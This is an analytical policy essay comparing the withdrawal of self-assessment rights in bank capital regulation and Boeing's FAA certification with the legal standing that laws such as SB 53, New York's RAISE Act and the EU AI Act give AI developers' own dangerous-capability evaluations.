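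The official reasons had also changed. In *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, Bowman (2026), speaking as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, treats the second calculation as a burden without a corresponding benefit. Bowman mainly wants to spare banks unnecessary work, whereas Tarullo distrusted the models. Strict and lenient regulators can both stop supporting a right that gives its holders no advantage.

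Under the proposal, banks would still influence their credit risk weights. A company that a bank's own rating system classes as investment grade would get a weight of 65% instead of the present 100%, provided that the system meets certain standards. On a $1 million loan with an 8% requirement, the bank would need $52,000 of capital instead of $80,000. Under the Collins Amendment's dual stack, a favourable opinion of a borrower could not reduce the bank's capital requirement in this way. The agencies would thus replace a large self-assessment right that had become worthless with a smaller one that can lower banks' capital requirements.

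They would also keep the models that already lower capital requirements. Bowman wants to extend market-risk modelling to more positions where the data are good enough, and the OCC (2026) describes the new standardised approach for market risk as a "credible fallback". Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that the proposal rejects the Basel output floor for market risk and says other countries may relax their own rules in response.

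The choice of models could reflect their merits, since supervisors can test market-risk models much sooner than loan models, and operational-risk models take the longest to test. It could equally reflect banks' readiness to fight for the models that are profitable for them. Either would lead to the same outcome here, and both probably contributed.

The agencies accepted comments until 18 June. Wolak (2026), in *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*, reported that banking and housing groups asked for changes and for a start no earlier than 2028. According to EconoTimes, Bowman testified on 1 December that the Federal Reserve expected to finish the rules shortly, without giving a date. For now, the largest American banks still have to run both calculations.

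### What else differs between the United States and the EU

It is tempting to conclude that European credit models would also lose their defenders if the EU raised its output floor to 100%. The American record supports this, but the two cases differ in other ways:

- European banks had used IRB to reduce their requirements since 2007 and had planned their lending around it. American banks never had the saving.
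- The Federal Reserve estimates stress losses with its own models. The EBA's stress tests start from banks' own projections, within common constraints, so European supervisors have a less independent substitute.
- American companies borrow more from bond markets and American banks sell more of their mortgages, so coarse risk weights for loans do less damage there.
- Only a handful of American banks have to use the models, while the ECB reviewed models at 65 banks. The EU therefore has more banks to compensate or overrule.

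Comparing credit-risk and market-risk models within the United States avoids most of these differences, because the same banks, regulators and legislators dealt with both. Regulators are about to withdraw the credit-risk models, which save banks no capital, and will keep the market-risk models, which do. The size of the saving therefore explains the outcome better than anything peculiar to American politics, although the better data on trading losses could also explain it.

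### Boeing's authority to certify its own aircraft

An airline cannot fly a new aircraft without an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft is safe to operate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for these certificates, but its Organization Designation Authorization programme allows approved companies to do certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, a separate unit of Boeing employees represents the FAA, so the company could finish an aircraft and issue its certificate.

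In November 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, after crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia killed 346 people. In February 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. FAA inspectors then issued the certificates themselves. The FAA left Boeing's other delegated powers in place, and in 2025 it renewed the company's general authorisation for three years.

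The decision was practicable because it was narrow. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told a Senate subcommittee that taking back all the work the agency delegated to industry would require roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Inspecting finished aircraft of two types was a far smaller job, since Boeing delivered about 300 of them in 2024, or six a week. The FAA has given no headcount for this work, but in later statements it has treated inspectors' time as the main thing it gave up.

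Boeing also had much less to lose than a bank that loses its models, because it faced no equivalent of the capital cliff. Its aircraft had to meet the same standard as before, with a different person signing the certificate. The company risked delays and lost control of its delivery schedule, but it could still sell a sound aircraft.

After the crashes, Boeing's position as one of America's largest exporters may have made it harder for the company to keep the right to issue certificates, although national-champion politics would normally have protected it. An exporter needs foreign regulators to trust its home authority's certificates, and China and the EU showed that foreign regulators would no longer simply follow the FAA when they grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did. Boeing was also poorly placed to resist while its best-selling aircraft could not fly, and any official who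 let it keep issuing certificates would have been blamed for a third crash.

Inspections could still miss defects after the FAA took back Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted four bolts. The FAA was issuing the certificates for that model when the aircraft left the factory. An inspector at the end of the line cannot easily see bolts behind a cabin wall, so catching the fault required more inspection earlier in production.

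The FAA gave this kind of reason for returning certification work to Boeing. On 29 September 2025, Boeing resumed issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA (FAA 2025). FAA inspectors spent the time this freed on critical stages of assembly. Over eight months, the FAA found similar production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own. On 20 July 2026, it let Boeing issue certificates for all aircraft of both types (FAA 2026).

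Having the FAA and Boeing issue certificates in alternating weeks was a better test than most supervisors get, because the FAA could compare its own work with the company's on aircraft from the same factory over the same period. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was watching. The comparison also reflects the quality of the factory's work more than the judgment of the people signing the certificates. If nearly every aircraft is sound, a strict inspector and a lax one will approve almost the same aircraft, and will differ only on a doubtful one that a customer is waiting for. German banks' models had also performed acceptably until the capital requirement depended on them.

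### Conditions that make withdrawal possible

The cases suggest four conditions that help explain why a self-assessment right was withdrawn. For comparison, the table also includes credit-risk models in the EU, where the authorities have restricted the right but not ended it. If a condition is equally present there, it cannot explain much about withdrawal by itself.

| Condition | Operational-risk models | US credit-risk models | Boeing's certificates | EU credit-risk models |
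|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms lose little | True for many banks | True since the Collins Amendment | Mostly true | True only for minor portfolios |
| Fallback is ready | Simple formula | Already in use | FAA inspectors | In use, but coarse for unrated companies |
| A shock shifts the blame | Partly | 2008 crisis | Two crashes | 2008 crisis |
| Authority can do the work | Needs little expertise | Federal Reserve stress tests | Yes, for this one task | Yes, but short of inspectors |

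A small private gain seems to be the most important factor in these withdrawals. It distinguishes operational-risk from credit-risk models in Basel, and credit-risk from market-risk models in the United States. It also fits the banks that gave up market-risk models voluntarily once the saving had shrunk. The relevant gain is how much better off a company is with the right than under the fallback. Boeing's authority was valuable, but the company kept most of that value when FAA inspectors took over. Political protection also seems to depend on this gain, since American banks fought hard over capital but much less over models that saved them no capital.

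To withdraw a self-assessment right, regulators need a fallback that is acceptable as well as available. The EU has had a standardised approach throughout, but it assigns the same risk weight to all unrated companies, which is a fair argument for keeping banks' own models. American regulators faced less of this objection because their largest banks were already subject to the standardised result.

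A shock is neither necessary nor sufficient for withdrawing a self-assessment right. Regulators withdrew the AMA without a single dramatic failure, while European banks kept the right to use their own credit models after the worst banking crisis in decades. Where a shock did help, it changed which decision officials would later have to defend, and change followed quickly. Congress acted within two years of the collapse of Lehman Brothers, and the FAA within nine months of the second crash. An authority that has no fallback ready by then may miss its chance to withdraw the right.

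The authority's capacity seems to matter more for how long a withdrawal lasts. The FAA was able to issue every certificate for years, but doing so kept inspectors from work it considered more useful, and it eventually handed the task back. The formula for operational risk places no comparable demand on bank supervisors. Sunk investment mattered least in all of these cases. Banks had paid in full for both operational-risk and credit-risk models, and that spending protected neither kind.

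Three withdrawals are too few to establish a general law, especially since authorities are most likely to attempt the ones they expect to win. But the American case shows that authorities can create the most important condition deliberately. Congress set the floor before regulators let banks use their credit models, so the banks never built their balance sheets around a saving they would later have to give up.

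## What legal standing AI developers' own evaluations have

When Congress set its capital floor, firms had not yet come to rely on the right to assess themselves, and legislators dealing with artificial intelligence are now in roughly the same position. The leading AI developers test their own models for dangerous abilities and decide what the results mean. A few laws have begun to refer to those tests. How hard it is to remove a developer's judgement from the law later will depend on the legal effect these laws give it.

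### How a developer judges its own model

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could carry out, or seriously help with, severe harms such as weapons development or cyberattacks. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for how the results affect its safeguards and release decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with a framework, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In a typical framework, the developer sets capability thresholds and commits to adding safeguards once a model crosses one.

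Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of Covid-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom it would otherwise have to recruit.

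On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged to be below CB-2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public gets the same model with stronger safeguards under the name Fable, and organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos.

Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which experts used the model on demanding research problems, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of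 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

The model saved experts a lot of time, but its judgement was still poor. Under Anthropic's policy, the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether that amounts to replacing a rare specialist.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, agreed with the decision but not with how Anthropic reached it. He said the company gathered a lot of data and then went by its overall impression, and he wanted to know what result would have put the model over the threshold. He also doubted that the method would detect a sudden improvement in advance. He thought Anthropic had decided wrongly on a separate threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research.

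Anthropic has admitted to some of this difficulty. It called its conclusion about Mythos 5, an earlier version, "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and held its conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, pointed out how much the decision depended on tests that need many human participants. In its policy, Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It can also move the threshold, and in May it revised CB-2 to match the threat it had in mind more closely (Anthropic, 2026).

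If Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5.2 was over the threshold, its policy would have committed it to extending protections at least as strong as its existing ones, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to a wider range of uses. Anthropic would also have had to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and recommend to policymakers ways to detect and respond to them. The policy would not have required it to cancel the release. Anthropic recommends much stronger security at this level for the whole industry, good enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the model, but says it cannot promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

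The practical difference might have been even smaller. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic added protections against novel weapons to Mythos 5 even though it had judged the model below CB-2.

### From a voluntary test to a legal requirement

The same evaluation can have very different legal effects. The table lists these effects from weakest to strongest, using the judgement about Mythos 5.2 as an example.

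| Legal standing | What the law does with the developer's assessment | Effect on the Mythos 5.2 judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing | Anthropic can act on it, ignore it or never make it |
| Published | Requires the developer to disclose its framework and results | Anthropic must publish the judgement but can act differently |
| Binding | Requires the developer to follow its published framework | Anthropic must apply the safeguards its framework attaches to the judgement |
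| Accepted | Treats the assessment as evidence that the developer has met a separate legal duty, or as a defence against lawsuits | The judgement helps Anthropic show that its safeguards were adequate |
| Decisive | Lets the assessment fix what the law requires | The judgement entitles Anthropic to use lighter safeguards |

The internal ratings-based (IRB) approach gives banks' estimates decisive standing. If a bank lowers its estimate of a borrower's probability of default, the capital it must hold falls, even though the rule is the same.

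A company's own assessment can be decisive even when a regulator supervises it. Supervisors approve and inspect banks' models, while Anthropic could release Mythos 5.2 without asking anyone for approval. AI developers have more freedom than banks because the law requires less of them, so there is less for their assessments to determine.

A developer has a self-assessment right when the law accepts its own assessment as meeting a requirement or lets that assessment set the requirement. A duty to publish an assessment does not create this right. A binding framework is a borderline case because the developer writes the rule it must obey, but doing so does not excuse it from a stricter rule.

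### California and New York enforce developers' own promises

In December 2026 the main laws give developers' assessments the following standing:

| Law | Standing | Who can challenge an assessment | Grounds | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding | State attorney general, in court | Missing or deficient documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breach of the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation |
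| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Binding | State attorney general, in court | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Accepted | European Commission, through its AI Office | Failure to evaluate the model, or to assess and reduce its risks, as the Act requires | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
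| US federal law | Voluntary | Nobody, under any AI statute | None | None |

The RAISE Act, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must describe how the developer sets its capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and reviews the results before release. A developer may change its framework at any time, but must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

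SB 53, in force since January 2026, has substantially the same wording on frameworks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the developer's plan. A developer with lax thresholds can therefore comply fully if it describes them properly and sticks to them.

Suppose New York's attorney general believed, once the Act was in force, that a developer had wrongly placed a model below its own threshold. The New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* does not include mistaken judgement among the grounds for a penalty. She could sue over a false or misleading statement, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. She would have a better case if the developer had skipped a test promised in its framework, or had found that the model crossed the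 threshold and then left out the safeguards. An attorney general can thus punish dishonesty and broken promises far more easily than poor judgement. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

Developers sometimes break promises, and outsiders may learn of it only from the developer. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had found its bioweapon filters switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The company downgraded its February verdict as a result. Whether a lapse like that breaks the law depends on what the developer promised about contractors in its framework.

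The legal standing of a developer's evaluations also depends on which of its documents the law enforces. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, and it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53. Both cover biological weapons, and Anthropic's evaluations serve both. But a company with two documents can put its ambitions in one and its enforceable commitments in the other, and a law that punishes only broken commitments gives it a reason to do so. Anthropic made its voluntary policy less absolute in February, but says it did so because it does not want to stop alone while less careful competitors carry on.

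The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer subject to the full duties. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the maximum fine in SB 53 fell from $10 million before the bill passed. The publicity of a lawsuit may be a bigger deterrent.

New York is preparing to enforce its law more actively than these penalties suggest. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement team on 17 November and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services has begun registering developers. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), a report on a Taiwanese news site, says a state university centre will help that office review the frameworks. The Act also gives the authorities some power to make rules,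 which could eventually lead to more specific requirements.

Illinois has passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends all three states' emphasis on transparency, arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation disagrees. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is insufficient when companies themselves report growing risks. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the state laws are seen as a first step, because legislators need to know what developers already do before they can require anything better, and published frameworks give them that information.

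### The EU accepts a code of practice as evidence

The EU AI Act imposes a substantive duty that the American state laws lack. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods and to assess and mitigate the risks it poses at EU level. A developer with a lax framework can therefore breach the Act even if it follows that framework fully. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

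The duty is vague, so the Act lets developers rely on a code of practice to show they have met it. Delaney and colleagues note that AI companies had extensive input into the code, and that it binds only those that sign it. Developers that have not signed must satisfy the Commission in another way.

A signatory to the Code still decides for itself whether a model's risk is acceptable. METR (2025) published a template framework, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, that includes a section for this decision. A developer could make a Mythos-style judgement there, send its reasoning to the AI Office and release the model without prior approval.

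The Commission can reject that judgement afterwards. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines. It can also require a developer to add safeguards, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, a far more serious sanction than either state attorney general has. But the Commission would need to show that the developer had failed in its duty under the Act, and there is so little settled science on novel weapons that both sides could find experts to support them.

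The EU therefore gives developers' assessments more legal weight than California does, but also gives an authority more power to overrule them. These two features tend to go together because a self-assessment can satisfy a substantive duty only if the law imposes one, and a legislature that imposes a demanding duty also has to decide whose measurements will count.

### Federal drafts could move American developers either way

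Congress had enacted no general rules for private AI systems by 4 November, according to 張, but several proposals are before it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would suspend state AI laws for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the draft would subject the leading developers to audits twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another text. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws. A third measure, the FRONTIER Act, has already been introduced in the House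 as H.R. 9925, and Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) covers it in detail.

These plans would have opposite effects on developers' assessments. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the frameworks would become voluntary again throughout the United States. Audits would add an outside check on a developer's claims. A power to block releases would let officials act on their own opinion of a model, with the developer's tests as evidence to weigh.

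The federal government has some power over releases even without an AI statute. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page kept by the software company Bike4Mind, records that access to those two models stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. Officials can use export controls against a model whether or not its developer has followed a safety framework. Anthropic has since released newer versions.

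### Proposals that would give developers' assessments more weight

A liability shield would be the most direct way to give a developer's own assessment more legal weight. People harmed with the help of an AI model can try to sue its developer for negligence. The developer can argue that it followed its safety framework, but a court may find the framework inadequate. A shield would make that defense much stronger, or even sufficient.

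California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The bill stalled in committee. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in Congress the same year, would have protected developers who published specified documents about their models from some lawsuits over mistakes made by professionals who use AI, such as doctors. It has not become law either.

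SB 813 relied on an outside certifier, so a developer's own assessment would not have decided the outcome by itself. But a certifier without its own tests would have had to rely largely on the developer's, and developers would have chosen and probably paid their certifiers. Certification would also have given developers a lasting financial benefit, which banks have but AI developers have so far lacked.

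Anthropic's published position is more cautious. It has proposed licensing evaluators, and it wants any federal override of state law to leave state statutory and common-law claims intact. Its Responsible Scaling Policy says that third parties should ideally determine whether a developer's argument for safety is good enough. But at a New York City Council hearing in October, according to 張, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not commit to automatically blocking the release of any model that failed independent safety tests.

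Developers could also gain standing without anyone proposing it. The duty of care in the Senate draft would require someone to decide what a careful AI developer does, and the most obvious evidence would be the leading companies' frameworks. In the EU, the Act provides for official technical standards, and developers who follow them will be presumed to have complied. This will protect them more than following the Code does now. How much it helps self-assessment will depend on whether the standards prescribe tests and pass marks or leave both to the developer.

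*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a requirement that advanced AI be safe, and adding more specific rules over time. It assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators, who have limited expertise, can judge those practices better than they can write detailed rules. The Basel Committee reasoned similarly when it let banks design their own rating systems and told supervisors to check them. The paper also assumes that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so it calls for close oversight and urgent work to build regulators' capacity. The plan depends on the later move towards specific rules, but by then developers will have organised their work around the principles, and some will have reasons to resist.

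### Whether a right can be entrenched before anyone grants it

In the United States, it is largely true that no authority has given AI developers anything like IRB, and a right that doesn't exist can't become entrenched. California's SB 53 has created little entrenchment. If the state replaced developers' frameworks with its own thresholds, companies would object to the new burden, but no more than they would have in 2025.

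The objection is weaker in the EU, where developers can already use the Code to show compliance. Signatories have organised their evaluations, documents and staff around it. If the Commission stopped accepting the Code, they would have to prove compliance in some other way, and the AI Office would have to judge each company's method separately. The added difficulty is probably still small, because enforcement has been possible for only four months.

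Developers' methods can also become the starting point for regulation before they have any legal standing. Banks built value-at-risk models for their own use before the Basel Committee agreed to let them use those models to calculate their capital requirements. New York's legislators found that the major AI developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and then required them by law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise what it and many competitors were already doing. Such precedents make a self-assessment right harder to refuse as well as harder to withdraw, so their effect is not entrenchment in the strict sense. The right is harder to refuse because a legislator in a hurry will find developers' frameworks ready to use and few official tests to put in their place.

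The lack of a grant so far is also a poor reason to delay setting limits. Once the first company relies on a liability shield for AI developers, the legislature that offered it can no longer easily limit it.

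## What an AI developer would lose if its self-assessment stopped counting

A bank that loses permission to use its own models must switch to the standardised approach, which is already in the rulebook. AI law has no comparable fallback. If an authority stopped accepting a developer's own evaluations, it would have to decide what the developer must do instead, and the developer's loss would depend mostly on that decision.

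### What could replace a developer's own evaluations

A developer would face a cliff like a bank's only if its fallback were both defined and more expensive. There are four obvious candidates:

| Fallback | What the developer would have to do | How ready it is | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Wait for another body to test the model | Few evaluators, with uncertain access | Some weeks of sales |
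| Compute threshold | Apply fixed safeguards to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing | Easy to check, but nobody has fixed the safeguards | Extra safeguards, some of them unnecessary |
| Delayed or staged release | Wait, or sell only to approved customers at first | Already in use, mostly by agreement | Most sales for some weeks |
| Ban | Stop releasing or developing the model | Easy to define | All revenue from the model |

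Outside evaluation has the most support. In its June proposals for legislation, Anthropic (2026) writes that "self-assessment is not enough", but accepts that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. It would give developers six months from a law's enactment to engage at least one evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also calls for rigorous third-party assessment of the leading companies.

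An outside body needs access to the model, and developers can refuse it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". That access was voluntary, and outside assessment that depends on the developer's consent is of little use as a fallback when an authority has just stopped trusting that developer. A law would therefore have to make access compulsory.

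A compute threshold is the closest equivalent to the standardised approach, since an official can apply it without understanding the model. It is also at least as coarse, because two models trained with the same amount of computing are treated the same even if only one could help make a weapon. Anthropic expects that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a threshold that is right today will later exclude some of the models it was meant to cover.

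Delay has the longest record. In June the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of partners, with officials approving access "customer by customer" (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). Developers have also held models back themselves. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026), and two days later Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But nobody learns more about a model during a delay unless somebody tests it.

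*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) comes closest to making a ban the fallback. It proposes that regulators stop development if evaluations reveal unacceptable danger, or if a developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests. One such assumption is that a model which fails a simplified task would also fail the dangerous task that the simplified one represents. Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified, so a regulator that applied their rule strictly might have to stop several companies at once. Those companies would lose more than any bank does when its self-assessment stops counting.

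### Whether a missing fallback makes withdrawal easier

An AI developer would arguably avoid the sudden loss that a bank would face. A bank has built its business on the lower of two capital requirements and would have to meet the higher one if its self-assessment stopped counting, whereas an AI developer has no second figure to meet. If California stopped relying on developers' frameworks, every model now on sale could stay on sale, no company would fall below a legal minimum, and no official would have to explain why customers had lost a service. The state could then take its time designing a replacement and phase it in. Companies might object, but they would find it hard to say how much they stood to lose.

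The opposite argument is that an authority that withdrew self-assessment would lose its main source of information about models that few outsiders can test. It could then leave those models unassessed or block them until someone devised a new method, and either might be worse than a flawed self-assessment. A bank supervisor who revokes a permission already knows which risk weights will apply instead. An AI authority would have to invent tests, recruit people to run them and defend both in court, probably during the scandal that had prompted the withdrawal.

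Companies may also fear a vague replacement for self-assessment more than a strict one. When the US government used export controls to cut off Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, its letter did not detail the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company inferred that officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. It replied that the same standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an interest in describing the standard that way, but without a published rule nobody could show that the company was wrong.

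The argument that withdrawal is harder seems stronger where the law actually relies on the self-assessment. Withdrawal is easy only if the regulator can accept having no replacement, and in that case the assessment was giving people little protection.

However, that difficulty is entrenchment only if granting the right makes the lack of a fallback worse. A legislature that refused to rely on developers' evaluations today would have no fallback either, so refusing the right would be about as awkward as withdrawing it. But granting it could easily make the problem worse, because officials who can use a developer's results have less reason to pay for tests of their own, while more people come to depend on the models. Anthropic's proposal would reduce this danger by having outside evaluators start work while developers' own assessments still counted.

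### The cost of waiting for an outside test

If an authority stops accepting a developer's evaluations and requires an outside body to repeat them, the developer loses roughly the model's weekly revenue times the weeks of delay, plus the price of the tests.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model would bring in $100 million a week and that the outside tests take six weeks and cost $10 million. The developer would lose $600 million in revenue and pay $10 million in fees. Doubling the price of the tests would add $10 million to the loss, while one more week of waiting would add $100 million. The fees would equal the lost revenue only if the delay lasted less than a day.

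Ten million dollars is probably a high estimate for the cost of the tests. Developers publish little about what evaluations cost, but Anthropic says that it, several private organisations and experts from two governments spent "thousands of hours" attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Even 10,000 hours at $500 an hour would cost $5 million. Biological tests with many human participants could cost more, but hardly as much as the delay.

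The delay itself may be less harmful than it looks. Many customers would keep paying for the previous model, so only the additional revenue from the new one is at risk. The outside body could also begin before the developer has finished its own tests. Delaney and colleagues note that METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before release, and that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. An outside evaluator given access at the start of such a period might add no delay. But some of these periods have been short compared with the roughly six months that OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally. If developers test for less time, an outside test of fixed length is more likely to delay the release.

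| Hypothetical case | Revenue lost per week | Weeks | Cost of tests | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, tests start when it is ready | $100 million | 6 | $10 million | $610 million |
| Same, but three-quarters of the revenue continues from the old model | $25 million | 6 | $10 million | $160 million |
| New model, tests start four weeks early | $100 million | 2 | $10 million | $210 million |
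| Model in wide use, withdrawn during the tests | $500 million | 6 | $10 million | $3.01 billion |
| Model in wide use, still on sale during the tests | None | 6 | $10 million | $10 million |

A large developer could afford the delays to a new model. Kahn (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion of annual revenue, so a loss of $610 million would be less than 1% of a year's sales. A small company whose only product was the delayed model would lose six weeks of revenue, more than a tenth of its annual total.

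Leading developers have accepted comparable delays without being ordered to. In November Anthropic announced a six-week delay. CyberScoop says the delay was to the model's release, but *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) says it was to training. The TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) also says the company put off training its next model, from November to January. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had accepted "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment".

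A company can choose when to make a voluntary delay, but an authority might impose one at a much worse time, such as the week after a competitor's launch. If every developer has to wait for the same tests, customers have nowhere else to go and most of the revenue is only postponed, whereas a developer that has to wait alone will see some of its customers sign contracts with its rivals. So a developer would probably resist losing self-assessment far more strongly if its competitors kept it than if they all lost it.

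The calculation also leaves out internal use. Developers use their newest models to help build the next ones, so a company barred from selling a model can still benefit from it. An order that also covered internal use would slow the company's research, which could hurt it more than losing six weeks of sales.

### Withdrawing a model that people already use

Once a model is in wide use, the developer has much more revenue at stake, and other companies would suffer too because they have built the model into their products and daily work. This is the AI case most like the capital cliff, which also hurts a bank's borrowers.

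A US order in June gives some idea of what a developer could lose. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported that the order came three days after launch, yet Anthropic already described Fable 5 as "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The order concerned foreign nationals, but the company said complying meant disabling both models for everyone.

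Critics blamed the government almost at once. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts demanded that the government reverse the order. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reports that European and Canadian leaders worried that Washington could arbitrarily cut off their countries' projects. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day.

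The blame that bank supervisors are said to fear is real in AI too, but it did not stop officials from taking the most drastic measure available. They may have reversed it because the review satisfied them that the models were safe enough, or because they gave way to pressure. Officials also did not withdraw a self-assessment right, since federal law had never given Anthropic's evaluations any standing.

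The damage could also have been greater. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. Customers who had used Fable 5 for three days could go back to a model they had used the week before. After a year of using Fable 5, they might have had to rebuild their products first.

One part of the bank argument doesn't apply to AI developers. Pushing a bank over the capital cliff weakens the bank its supervisor is supposed to protect, but losing $3 billion of sales would make an AI developer poorer without making its model more dangerous. An AI safety authority would therefore face less conflict between enforcing its rules and achieving their purpose. The main exception is security work. Anthropic says that people who defend computer systems use such models every day, so withdrawing one could leave those systems less well protected.

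### How quickly evaluations go out of date

Banks' past spending on models explained little of their resistance, and such spending should explain even less of AI developers' resistance. A bank's record of which borrowers defaulted in 2009 is still useful in 2026 because it shows what a severe recession does to certain kinds of companies. An evaluation of an AI model is mainly about that model, so Anthropic's Fable 5, launched in June, and Fable 5.2, launched in November, each needed their own tests.

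The longer a firm's risk measurements stay useful, the more it could lose if its self-assessment stopped counting. Suppose a bank and an AI developer each spend $20 million a year on measuring risk, and what they buy loses value evenly over its useful life. If the bank's data last ten years, the bank has on average $100 million of past spending that is still useful. If the developer's evaluations last six months, the developer has $5 million. Trained staff, secure laboratories and methods for designing tests last longer, but the developer would need most of those to prepare for an outside evaluation anyway.

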